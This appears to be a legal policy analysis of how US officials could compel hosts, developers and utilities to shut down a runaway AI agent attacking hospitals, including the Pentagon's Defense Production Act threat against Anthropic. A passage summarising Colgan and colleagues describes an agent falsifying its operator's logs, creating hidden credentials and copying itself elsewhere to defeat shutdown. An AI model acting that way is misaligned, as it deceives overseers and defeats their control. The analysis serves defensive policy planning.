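Two episodes from the Second World War support this, both under the Second War Powers Act of 1942, whose allocation clause used nearly the same words as Title I. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their workers and equipment would move to mines producing metals the war effort needed. The gold mines had been operating legally. Their owners later sought compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them none.

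The other case concerned a fuel oil dealer in Washington that had delivered thousands of gallons without collecting ration coupons. The government barred the dealer from handling oil for about a year. In *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that the power to allocate a scarce material included the power to take it away from someone who wasted it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that uses scarce computing capacity to break into hospital computer systems.

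Government lawyers could also point out that the 1942 law applied only if the President was satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage, a condition that Section 101(a) does not contain. They could cite the Commerce Department's examples of directives, which include stopping production and prohibiting the use of a facility. And since Congress has made infrastructure protection part of national defense, they could argue that an order keeping an attacker off the hospitals' networks promotes national defense directly, even if no one receives more of anything.

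### The case against

All of those examples involved a shortage of something the government wanted. The Board closed the gold mines to get copper, and FEMA kept masks in the country so that American hospitals could use them. Even in *Steuart*, the Court distinguished allocating oil from punishing the dealer, and said it would readily have agreed with the dealer if the order had been a punishment. An AI company could argue that the same reasoning excludes an order whose real purpose is safety, because the government does not want the agent's servers for any other use.

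The Commerce Department's rules strengthen this objection. They permit allocations only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on those orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy. Neither condition fits an AI agent attacking hospitals from a rented server rack. A President could sign the order himself and claim that the rules bind only the department, or the department could amend them, but either step would make it obvious that the government was doing something new.

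The rest of the Act also concerns production. Its declared purpose is to maintain an industrial base that can meet the country's defense needs, and Title III helps companies expand through loans and purchases. Title II of the 1950 Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Because Congress deliberately gave up the power to take over a business, a judge might hesitate to find a power to close one in Title I.

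Baker describes the allocation clause as the sort of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". This gives a company's lawyers a serious argument under the major questions doctrine.

The government seems to have a stronger argument about the word "allocate" than about purpose. It could therefore best defend a small order, addressed to a host, with some real connection to supply.

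### A draft order to a host

Suppose that in Variant B officials have found the building where the agent runs. A directive to the host might contain five clauses:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that ending the agent's attacks on hospitals and utilities is necessary to protect critical infrastructure.
2. From 6 p.m. today, the host may not run the agent, or let anyone run it, on the servers it leases to the operator.
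3. The host must preserve the contents of those servers for federal investigators.
4. The host must offer the freed capacity, at its usual price, to hospitals and utilities that are restoring their systems.
5. The order ends after 30 days unless the government renews it.

The host would probably be somewhat relieved to comply, since the order protects it from lawsuits by its customer. The operator would be more likely to challenge the order in court, because it would have lost its service and perhaps its business, and it may believe that it can bring the agent back under control.

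The first clause is fairly safe if the evidence shows that the agent is attacking many hospitals from this building. The third is more doubtful. The President can attach conditions to an allocation, but preserving evidence has little to do with distributing computing capacity, and prosecutors have better tools for it. A cautious drafter would leave the third clause out and request preservation of the evidence separately.

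The serious challenge would be to the second clause. The operator would argue that the government is banning its software and calling the ban an allocation. The fourth clause is meant to answer this by making the order resemble the closing of the gold mines, because the servers would stop one use to serve another that the country needs more. Hospitals recovering from a cyberattack do often need clean machines, so the clause has some basis.

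The order might still look like a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the department's stated reason contrived. The operator's lawyers would ask which hospitals had requested the capacity and whether the host had other machines to offer them. If the host had a thousand idle servers, the government could have supplied every hospital without disturbing the agent. Officials would have a much stronger case if they had found a hospital with a real need before drafting the order.

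The government could also try using a priority order to rent the agent's machines and then leave them switched off. The host rents out servers, so it could not refuse on the ground that it does not perform this service. Nor could it say that the government had not met its usual terms if the government paid the usual price. But a priority order entitles the buyer to a service and does not clearly entitle it to particular machines, so the host could fill the order from its spare capacity and leave the agent running. To be sure of displacing the agent, the government might have to rent the entire building, which would be expensive and would evict the other tenants, perhaps including some of the hospitals.

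The fifth clause causes little trouble. Thirty days should be long enough for engineers to remove the agent, and the government could renew the order if removal took longer. A judge could suspend the order sooner, but would have to consider what the agent might do once it was running again.

The same directive would be harder to defend in Variant A, where the developer runs the agent on its own servers and refuses to stop. An AI company that does not rent out its servers could argue that the government had no real plan to use them for anything else. A one-year criminal penalty also might not deter a developer who thinks the government is wrong, so officials would probably need an injunction as well. In Variant C, Title I is useful against a foreign operator who rents American machines, because the order goes to the host and the government does not have to prove a foreign interest in property.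 Title I does not give the President authority over a host in another country.

### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against an AI company for the opposite purpose, to keep a model available. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited certain uses of its Claude models, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted these terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum requiring all the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

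Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. The administration also raised the possibility of labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would discourage or prevent defense contractors from using its products.

The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own restrictions. Officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They did not want to have to ask a company during an operation whether its terms of service allowed what the law already allowed. Other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon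 Musk's xAI had done so for classified work too.

Anthropic replied that it wanted to keep supplying the military and objected to only two uses. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled a kind of mass domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also called the government's two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Rozenshtein makes the same point.

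Senators Warren and Kim criticized the threat in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, objecting that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize industrial resources in emergencies. Rozenshtein adds that Republicans had earlier condemned as overreach President Biden's much milder use of the Act, which only required AI companies to report information under Title VII.

Anthropic refused on February 26, the day before the deadline, and the Pentagon did not use the Act as it had threatened. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's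 measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case.

No court therefore ruled on whether Title I could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude. The outcome suggests that the government doubted it would win, or at least preferred a method that did not require it to prove its case. Ending its own purchases from Anthropic was much easier than forcing the company to sell.

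### New terms or a new model

Rozenshtein's analysis, published two days before the deadline, distinguishes two demands the government might have made. The government could have demanded the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or it could have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests.

On the first demand, the government could argue that it wants the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, on different terms of sale. The power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary seems to cover terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the government would be ordering a product the company does not make. Charlie Bullock, who surveyed federal powers over AI, thought neither argument was certain to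 win. Rozenshtein leans slightly toward the government because the allocation clause is so broad.

Baker reports that agencies including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think the Act lets the government order a product from a company that does not make it. He disagrees, arguing that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it had meant to grant it.

This matters most for the second demand, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Even there, the government could point to the Act's definition of services, which covers work needed to develop a critical technology item, and describe the retraining as such work. The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. One magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The government would have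 a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does authorize compulsion, than the FBI had under a general statute about court orders. Rozenshtein still thinks courts might balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

### The First Amendment

Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question, because the amendment generally forbids the government to compel speech as well as to suppress it. If a developer's choices about what its model will and won't do are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to change them compels the company to express values it rejects.

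The law on this is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that a social media company's selection and arrangement of posts can be protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. A model's answers are even further removed from human editing, since nobody at the company has read them in advance. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But Anthropic had deliberately trained its model to behave in certain ways and had publicly explained why, which resembles expression more than an automatic ranking of videos does.

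An order to turn off an agent would not compel anyone to speak, but it might stop speech, and courts are usually hostile to government orders that do so in advance. Whether the First Amendment barred the order would depend on what the agent had been doing. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the owner from closure, because the state was responding to conduct that had nothing to do with the books. An agent that breaks into hospitals' computer systems and demands payment is in much the same position, because the government would be acting against the break-ins rather than the text the agent produces while it works.

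The argument would be weaker if stopping the agent meant switching off a chatbot that millions of people use, or if officials seemed to dislike the model's opinions. The San Francisco ruling shows how a judge may react when the government punishes a developer soon after a public quarrel. A stop order to a company that had been criticizing the administration would need especially strong evidence of danger.

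### From an order to supply to an order to stop

Rozenshtein's distinction between an existing product and a new one is also helpful for stop orders. Hosts routinely suspend customers for unpaid bills or spam, so a directive to suspend another account would require only what they already do. An order to a developer to write software that can find and disable escaped copies of its model would be more like the demand on Apple, and the developer could object that it has never performed such a service. In the test case, the developer has no means of shutting down the operator's agent, so an order to the developer would have to be of this more difficult kind.

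The link to national defense would also be easier to see in an AI emergency, because the government could point to the hospitals. In February the Pentagon would have had to explain why it needed Claude in particular when other companies had agreed to its terms. But Title I is for supplying things, so a stop order would fit it less well than an order to supply Claude would have.

Timing would favor the government more than it did in February. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with any formal order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A company that complied with a stop order would have switched off the agent before a court heard its request. Even if the company won a week later, engineers would have had that week to work on the agent while it was off.

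Baker also observes that having a power available can be enough for the government to get results through consultation. This did not work with Anthropic, which had publicly objected and was prepared to lose the contract. It would probably work better with a data-center company that had never heard of the agent before officials called. That company would need a reason to break its contract and some assurance that it would not be held liable for doing so. The government can offer both under Title I, as long as the Act is in force.

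## The Defense Production Act: demands for information and industry agreements

Officials cannot send an order to a data-center company until they know which one is hosting the agent. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) would help them find out, because it lets the President demand information from almost any business. Section 708 (50 U.S.C. 4558) might make an order unnecessary, because it lets competing companies agree in advance, with government approval, on what they will do in a crisis. Neither section lets the government force anyone to switch off an AI system.

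### What the government can demand

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, premises and other property. He doesn't need to declare an emergency or show a foreign connection. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and check that no federal agency already has adequate data. The demand must also be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act. Since 2003, the authority has expressly included obtaining information for studies of the country's industrial base.

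Willful refusal carries the same maximum penalty as defying a Title I order, a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Officials may not disclose information that the company asks them to keep confidential unless the President determines that secrecy would harm the national defense.

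Section 705 is not among the four provisions of the Act that the Congressional Research Service lists as never expiring, so it lapses with Title I. However, its text extends the power to demand information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. Investigators could probably keep demanding records during a lapse, since the two-year period would otherwise have no effect. A company could still object that a demand must serve the administration of the Act, and that little is left to administer after a lapse. This objection would be weak if officials were investigating a breach of an earlier order, but stronger if the AI incident was new.

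### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey defense-related industries, and in 1994 it published an assessment of the AI sector. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went much further, telling the department to make developers of the most capable models report on their training runs, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. The order did not cite section 705, but Bullock and colleagues infer from its wording and from remarks by the Commerce Secretary that section 705 was the main legal basis.

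The department said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports, but it published no details. That September it proposed a formal rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on planned training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and on large clusters. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none appears to have followed. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later President could restore the reporting requirement with a new order.

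Critics called the reporting duty a misuse of a production statute. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief, Mehra (2025) argued that the Act exists to secure supplies in a crisis. Mehra objected that the order collected disclosures about threats that had not materialized and about matters like discrimination and job losses, which have little to do with defense.

Bullock and colleagues had already answered much of this in 2024. They pointed out that section 705 does not require an emergency, and argued that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. The department had also studied security before, in a 2018 assessment of suppliers for the C-17 military transport plane that gave more than ten pages to spending on physical and cyber security. But Bullock and colleagues conceded that the order was unusual, because earlier surveys were snapshots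 and this one had no end date. They also quoted the first President Bush, who said in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

No court ruled on the dispute. Bullock and colleagues' reading seems to fit the text better, since a company can report a test result without restricting its production. Mehra's objection to the order's sprawling purposes is stronger, but it would hardly apply to the test case, because even Mehra accepts that most people would now count protecting power grids from cyberattacks as national security. The government could also tie its demand to Title I by explaining that it needs the information to decide whether to issue an allocation order.

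### Tracing the agent

In Variant B, officials might know whose model the agent is built on but not who is running the agent. They could ask the developer which firms it has licensed to modify the model, then ask those firms where they run their agents. The host could tell officials which machines the operator rents and whether anyone has recently moved files about the size of the model to another site. IEEPA's power to demand records would cover this information only if a foreigner had an interest in the property.

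Privacy law limits what the host can hand over. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, officials can generally get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena that an agency issues itself, but they usually need a warrant for the customer's stored content. Officials could therefore probably use Section 705 to identify the operator, but not to search the rented servers for a copy of the agent.

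The host might also be entitled to object before it complies. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave them no chance to seek review first. A host's customer list is quite like a hotel register. A judge might let the government skip that review if lives were in immediate danger, and many hosts would presumably answer without objecting.

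The bigger problem may be that a company can only report what it knows. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. If the Commerce Department had asked every leading developer on July 16 whether the agents were theirs, OpenAI might truthfully have answered that it had no reason to think so, though the question might have prompted its staff to look sooner.

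The confidentiality rule could also cause delays. If one host reports that the agent has copied itself to two others, officials will want to warn the rest of the industry. If the reporting host has requested confidentiality, they would need a determination from the President before naming that host. The President could make the determination in minutes, but someone would have to remember to request it.

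In Variant A, officials already know where the agent is, so section 705 would mainly help them collect evidence for another order. In Variant C, they could question an American host about its foreign customer but would have little power over a host abroad. An inspector could use section 705 to enter a data center and reach the right server, but would have no authority to unplug it.

### How companies make a section 708 agreement

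Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors about what to produce or whom to serve. Section 708 gives companies a defense if they act under a voluntary agreement that the President has initiated and the government has approved. The text on GovInfo sets out the steps:

1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that there may be a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it.
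2. The official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching any company, and gets the Attorney General's permission to go ahead.
3. The government gives at least seven days' public notice of a meeting to draft the agreement. The official chairs it, antitrust officials attend, and the public can come unless the subject is sensitive.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
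5. The Attorney General publishes a finding that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.

An agreement lasts five years, and the government can renew it. Participants may adopt "plans of action" that set out how they will implement the agreement.

The statutory waiting periods add up to less than three weeks, but the whole process takes months. On March 27, 2020, President Trump delegated the power to two cabinet secretaries for the COVID-19 response. FEMA held a public meeting on May 21, and its agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on August 17. The first plan of action, for protective equipment such as masks, followed in December. FEMA already had procedural rules for such agreements, so it did not have to write them. Peacetime agreements seem no quicker. When President Trump invoked the Act in June 2026 so that munitions makers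 could cooperate, the effort had already taken nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

In 2009, Congress added a faster procedure for events that degrade or destroy critical infrastructure. If the President personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary, the official can skip the ten-day consultation and publish the notices as soon as practicable. An attack by an agent that had disabled hospitals and utilities would probably qualify. But the Attorney General would still have to make the finding, and the companies would have to agree on the wording while the agent was running, so it would be much better to have the agreement ready beforehand.

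### An agreement to refuse service

Developers and hosts could probably use section 708 to agree in advance on how to deal with a runaway system. A plan of action might require every participant, once a named federal official confirms that an agent is out of control, to suspend the agent's accounts, refuse to rent it new machines and share technical signs that help others recognize copies of it. Developers could also promise to shut down any of their own systems that met the same test. The plan would be most useful in Variant B, where an agent removed by one host may try to move to another.

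The companies may not need the antitrust defense. Although an agreement among competitors not to serve someone looks like a boycott, which can be illegal, a host that turns away an agent attacking hospitals is not trying to hurt a competitor. Antitrust officials also seem unconcerned about such cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company was working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for a waiver.

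The current argument about exemptions is mostly over AI companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down development together (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that regulators or rivals could treat such a pact as an agreement to restrict output. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that the companies want to keep challengers out. Bullock and colleagues suggested in 2024 that section 708 could cover agreements to pause or to limit the growth of training runs.

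His suspicion is also a reason to be careful about an agreement on shutdowns, because the largest hosts should not be able to decide among themselves that a small rival's model is dangerous. Section 708 offers some protection because participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, the government must actively supervise the agreement, and the Attorney General can end it at any time. Senators Banks and Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control and a few other threats. This exemption would help hosts recognize the agent, but as NDTV Profit describes the bill, it would not cover a joint refusal to serve the agent.

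For a host, the most valuable part of section 708 may be its defense against contract claims. A company sued for breaking a contract can defend itself by proving that the breach was caused mainly by action it took during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement, though it must still limit the customer's losses. The Act's other liability shield protects only companies that are complying with a government rule or order. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports no published court decisions on how far section 708's protection extends. A careful plan would therefore specify who can trigger the plan and what each participant must then do.

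The weakness of such an agreement is that nobody has to join. The developer in Variant A could stay out, or sign and then break its promise, and section 708 sets no penalty for either. Small hosts might never hear of the agreement, and an agent that needs only modest hardware could move to one of them. A foreign host could sign, but the defense would not protect it from its own country's competition law. But section 708 is permanent, so an agreement would survive even if Congress let Title I lapse in December.

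### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not set up a common government-appointed auditor.

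The accord does not appear to rely on section 708. The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* do not mention the Defense Production Act or antitrust law, and press accounts mention no finding by the Attorney General. Mondaq's primer on section 708, published in October, lists only two uses of it in Trump's second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and at those meetings they will probably have no more antitrust protection than other competitors.

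The companies promise controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and to fix any problems they find. An outside auditor might well catch the sort of weakness that let OpenAI's agents escape in July. But the published commitments include no promise to shut down a system that has escaped control, or to refuse service to someone else's escaped system. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, whose companies run the two largest cloud businesses in the country, attended the meeting but did not sign.

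The administration could still use the accord as the basis for a section 708 agreement, since the companies have already agreed to keep meeting. It would need to include the cloud companies, appoint a Senate-confirmed official as chair and get the Attorney General's approval. Judging by the munitions agreement, this would take until mid-2027.

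## Cutting electricity to a data center

When a company will not or cannot turn off its servers, the government might tell the electric utility, which has no reason to protect a runaway agent, to cut power to the building. But Congress wrote the federal powers over electricity mainly to keep it flowing, and most data centers can run for a day or more without the grid.

### Why a power cut comes last

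Colgan and colleagues studied this option in their white paper and came away pessimistic. If the United States decided tomorrow that it had to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, they conclude, neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. They rank grid disconnection last of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise, and they explain how each response can fail:

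| Response | Who carries it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or operator | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the agent and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
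| Shut down the facility | Data-center company | The company is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Compel network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, data-center company | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

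A capable agent can cause several of these failures, so they could easily happen together. In the paper's scenario, the agent feeds its operator falsified logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates new credentials under the operator's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of what to cancel. Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to make every earlier response fail at once, so such a failure would not be a run of bad luck.

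The case for a power cut is weaker because an agent clever enough to defeat the first five responses has probably also planned to copy itself to another building. A power cut is therefore most useful against an agent that can outwit its operator but cannot easily relocate, perhaps because the model is too large for most of the machines it could hijack.

Their five reasons a power cut could fail include the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. They consider the courts a more realistic route. They also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

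### Section 202(c) and the missing power to disconnect

In an electricity emergency, the government usually relies on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The U.S. Code allows its use during a war, or when a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating equipment or fuel, or "other causes" create an emergency. The Energy Secretary, who has held this power since 1977, may then order temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity without notice or a hearing. The Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority* explains that nobody has to request an order first.

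The list of things the Secretary of Energy can order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act does not include disconnecting a customer. Government lawyers could argue that a power over delivery includes deciding who gets no delivery. They could quote the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, which says the section gives broad discretion to temporarily require "almost any change" to the operation of the electricity system.

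The rest of the section makes that reading hard to support. Every item on the list involves supplying or moving electricity. Another subsection aims to "insure continuity of service to customers" and requires utilities to distribute shortages without undue prejudice to anyone. The Federal Power Act also generally leaves retail electric service, including sales to data centers, to the states. After the tariff ruling on IEEPA, a judge might be reluctant to add an unlisted power to a statute that lists several.

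The trigger is another obstacle because "other causes" comes at the end of a list of electricity problems, so a judge would probably read it to mean other electricity problems. An agent that locks hospital records while power is plentiful does not create an electricity problem.

The government would have a better case if the agent had knocked power plants offline. Grid operators already cut off some customers in a severe shortage to protect the rest of the system. The Secretary could argue that some customers have to lose power and that the data center running the agent should be first. But that argument would apply only during the shortage.

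### How the Energy Department used section 202(c) in 2025 and 2026

Recent orders show how far an administration will stretch the section, mostly to increase the supply of electricity. In May 2025 the department ordered Consumers Energy to keep running a sixty-three-year-old Michigan coal plant that was due to retire the following week, after years of planning (Klass and Owen, *The President and the Power Grid*, 2026). State and federal regulators had already determined that the region did not need the plant. The paper calls the order unprecedented in several ways and describes litigation over whether anyone should have incurred the cost and who should pay it.

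During a storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order affecting how much electricity data centers would draw from the grid. Before the order, it was unclear whether data centers would cut back at all in such an emergency, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026).

A clearer example came on May 18, when a heat wave arrived while many power plants were closed for spring maintenance. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., expected more than 40 gigawatts of generating capacity to be offline that day, according to TMIA's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads*. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) reports that the department allowed PJM, for three days, to direct data centers and other large customers to run their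 backup generators as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts.

The department had issued six such authorizations between May and July, for PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana. Some only extended earlier ones, and the grid operators told Spotlight PA (2026) that they had not yet needed to use the authority.

Press reports, including *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026), described the May order as permission to "curtail" data centers. The word accurately describes the effect on the grid, but nothing inside the data centers has to stop, because the order covered only customers with backup generation and moved them from grid power to their own generators. To stop an agent, the Secretary would also have to order those generators to stay off.

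The Department of Energy's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations applies section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to any company that "owns or operates" facilities for generating electricity. A data center operator with diesel generators arguably fits that description, so the Secretary of Energy could send an order directly to it. But both the rule and the statute provide for orders to generate electricity, and an order to generate none would be a strange use of that power.

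### Is a runaway agent a grid security emergency?

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid and solar storms. In some circumstances it could support a real stop order. The U.S. Code defines a "grid security emergency" as the occurrence or imminent danger of one of two things:

- a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, or a geomagnetic storm, that disrupts the electronics or networks on which critical electric infrastructure depends, with significant adverse effects on its reliability;
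- a direct physical attack on that infrastructure, with similar effects.

An agent that only attacks hospitals does not qualify, however many people it hurts. Neither does one that has broken into only a utility's billing systems, because the grid can run without them. The agent in the test case has broken into utilities, and its status would depend on whether it had reached the systems that control power lines and plants, or was about to. Imminent danger is enough, so the President would not have to wait for a blackout.

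The word "malicious" would cause more argument. A company's lawyers could say that malice requires a person with a harmful purpose, and that nobody wanted this agent to attack anything. They could add that Congress included one kind of disruption that has no attacker, geomagnetic storms, but did not mention software accidents. The government could reply that engineers routinely call code malicious because of what it does, and that an agent that breaks into control systems and demands payment is doing what a human extortionist would do. The government's reading seems to fit the section's purpose better, since a grid operator needs the same protection whoever began the attack, but no court appears to have considered the question.

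If the President identifies such an emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary may order whatever "emergency measures" he judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the infrastructure. The section does not limit these measures to supplying electricity, and they can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure in the United States. A utility certainly qualifies, so the Secretary could order it to disconnect the building the attack is coming from.

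A large data center that draws electricity from high-voltage transmission lines is arguably a "user" of critical electric infrastructure, so the Secretary might be able to order the host to shut down the servers that are attacking the grid instead of cutting its power. This would in effect be a stop order. The major questions doctrine would be a smaller obstacle than usual because the order would cover one building and serve the purpose Congress had in mind. A small host on a local distribution line would be harder to reach, since the definition of critical electric infrastructure covers only the bulk-power system.

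The section has drawbacks even where it applies. An order expires after 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue it only if the President signs a new determination each time. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $1 million a day before adjustment for inflation, which would worry a utility more than a leading AI developer. The section protects a company from Federal Power Act penalties for obeying an order, but it does not expressly protect a utility from a contract claim by the customer it disconnected.

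No President appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so officials would also be using the power for the first time. Congress gave the Department of Energy 180 days to write procedures, and the department published its rule about a year and a half after that deadline (Department of Energy, 2018). The national emergency over the grid that President Trump declared in August 2026 rests on a different statute, IEEPA, and concerns foreign equipment (King & Spalding, *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System*, 2026).

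### What a state could do

States have more authority than the federal government over retail electricity service, and some have begun to use it on data centers. The leading example is Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, which covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. If such a customer connects after 2025, its utility must arrange in advance a way to cut its load when a power shortage has already led to blackouts. In an emergency, the state's grid operator can also tell large customers with backup generators to switch to them or reduce their demand.

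This law, too, applies only during a shortage of electricity, so it gives Texas officials no reason to disconnect anyone when there is enough power. Many sites that could run an agent also draw much less than 75 megawatts. Still, the law requires utilities to prepare the equipment and procedures for disconnecting a very large customer, which would be useful to an official who had legal authority from another source.

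That authority might come from the state's disaster law, which counts a "cybersecurity event" as a possible disaster and lets the governor commandeer private property, with compensation, to respond to one. On its face, the law would let a Texas governor take over a rack of servers and have it switched off. No governor appears to have tried this, and a company would certainly challenge it. Still, the provision suggests that Colgan and colleagues' conclusion about state officials may be a little too broad, at least for Texas.

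In the mid-Atlantic, the pressure for change comes mainly from the grid operator, PJM. Patel's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026) reports that PJM adopted a broader response to data-center demand in August 2026, including new curtailment rules. Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy* reports that when PJM suggested proposed data centers might have no guarantee of power in an emergency, many people questioned whether it had the legal authority to enforce that. An operator unsure whether it may cut off a data center to prevent a blackout is unlikely to do so voluntarily because of a misbehaving AI system.

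### Batteries, generators and three events in Virginia

Data center owners sell reliability, so they design their facilities to work through a grid outage. Batteries take over immediately and usually last several minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The fuel on site commonly lasts a day or two, and the generators can keep running as long as trucks bring more.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, has had at least three since 2024:

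- In July 2024 a brief fault on a transmission line led about 60 data centers, drawing 1.5 gigawatts, to switch to their own power. They did not return automatically and stayed off the grid for several hours, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site.
- In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. The data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, writes Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing Virginia's environmental regulator.
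- On July 22, 2026, after a line in Ashburn failed, data centers dropped off the grid within seconds. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the lost demand at 3.8 gigawatts, and PJM called it the largest event of its kind in its history.

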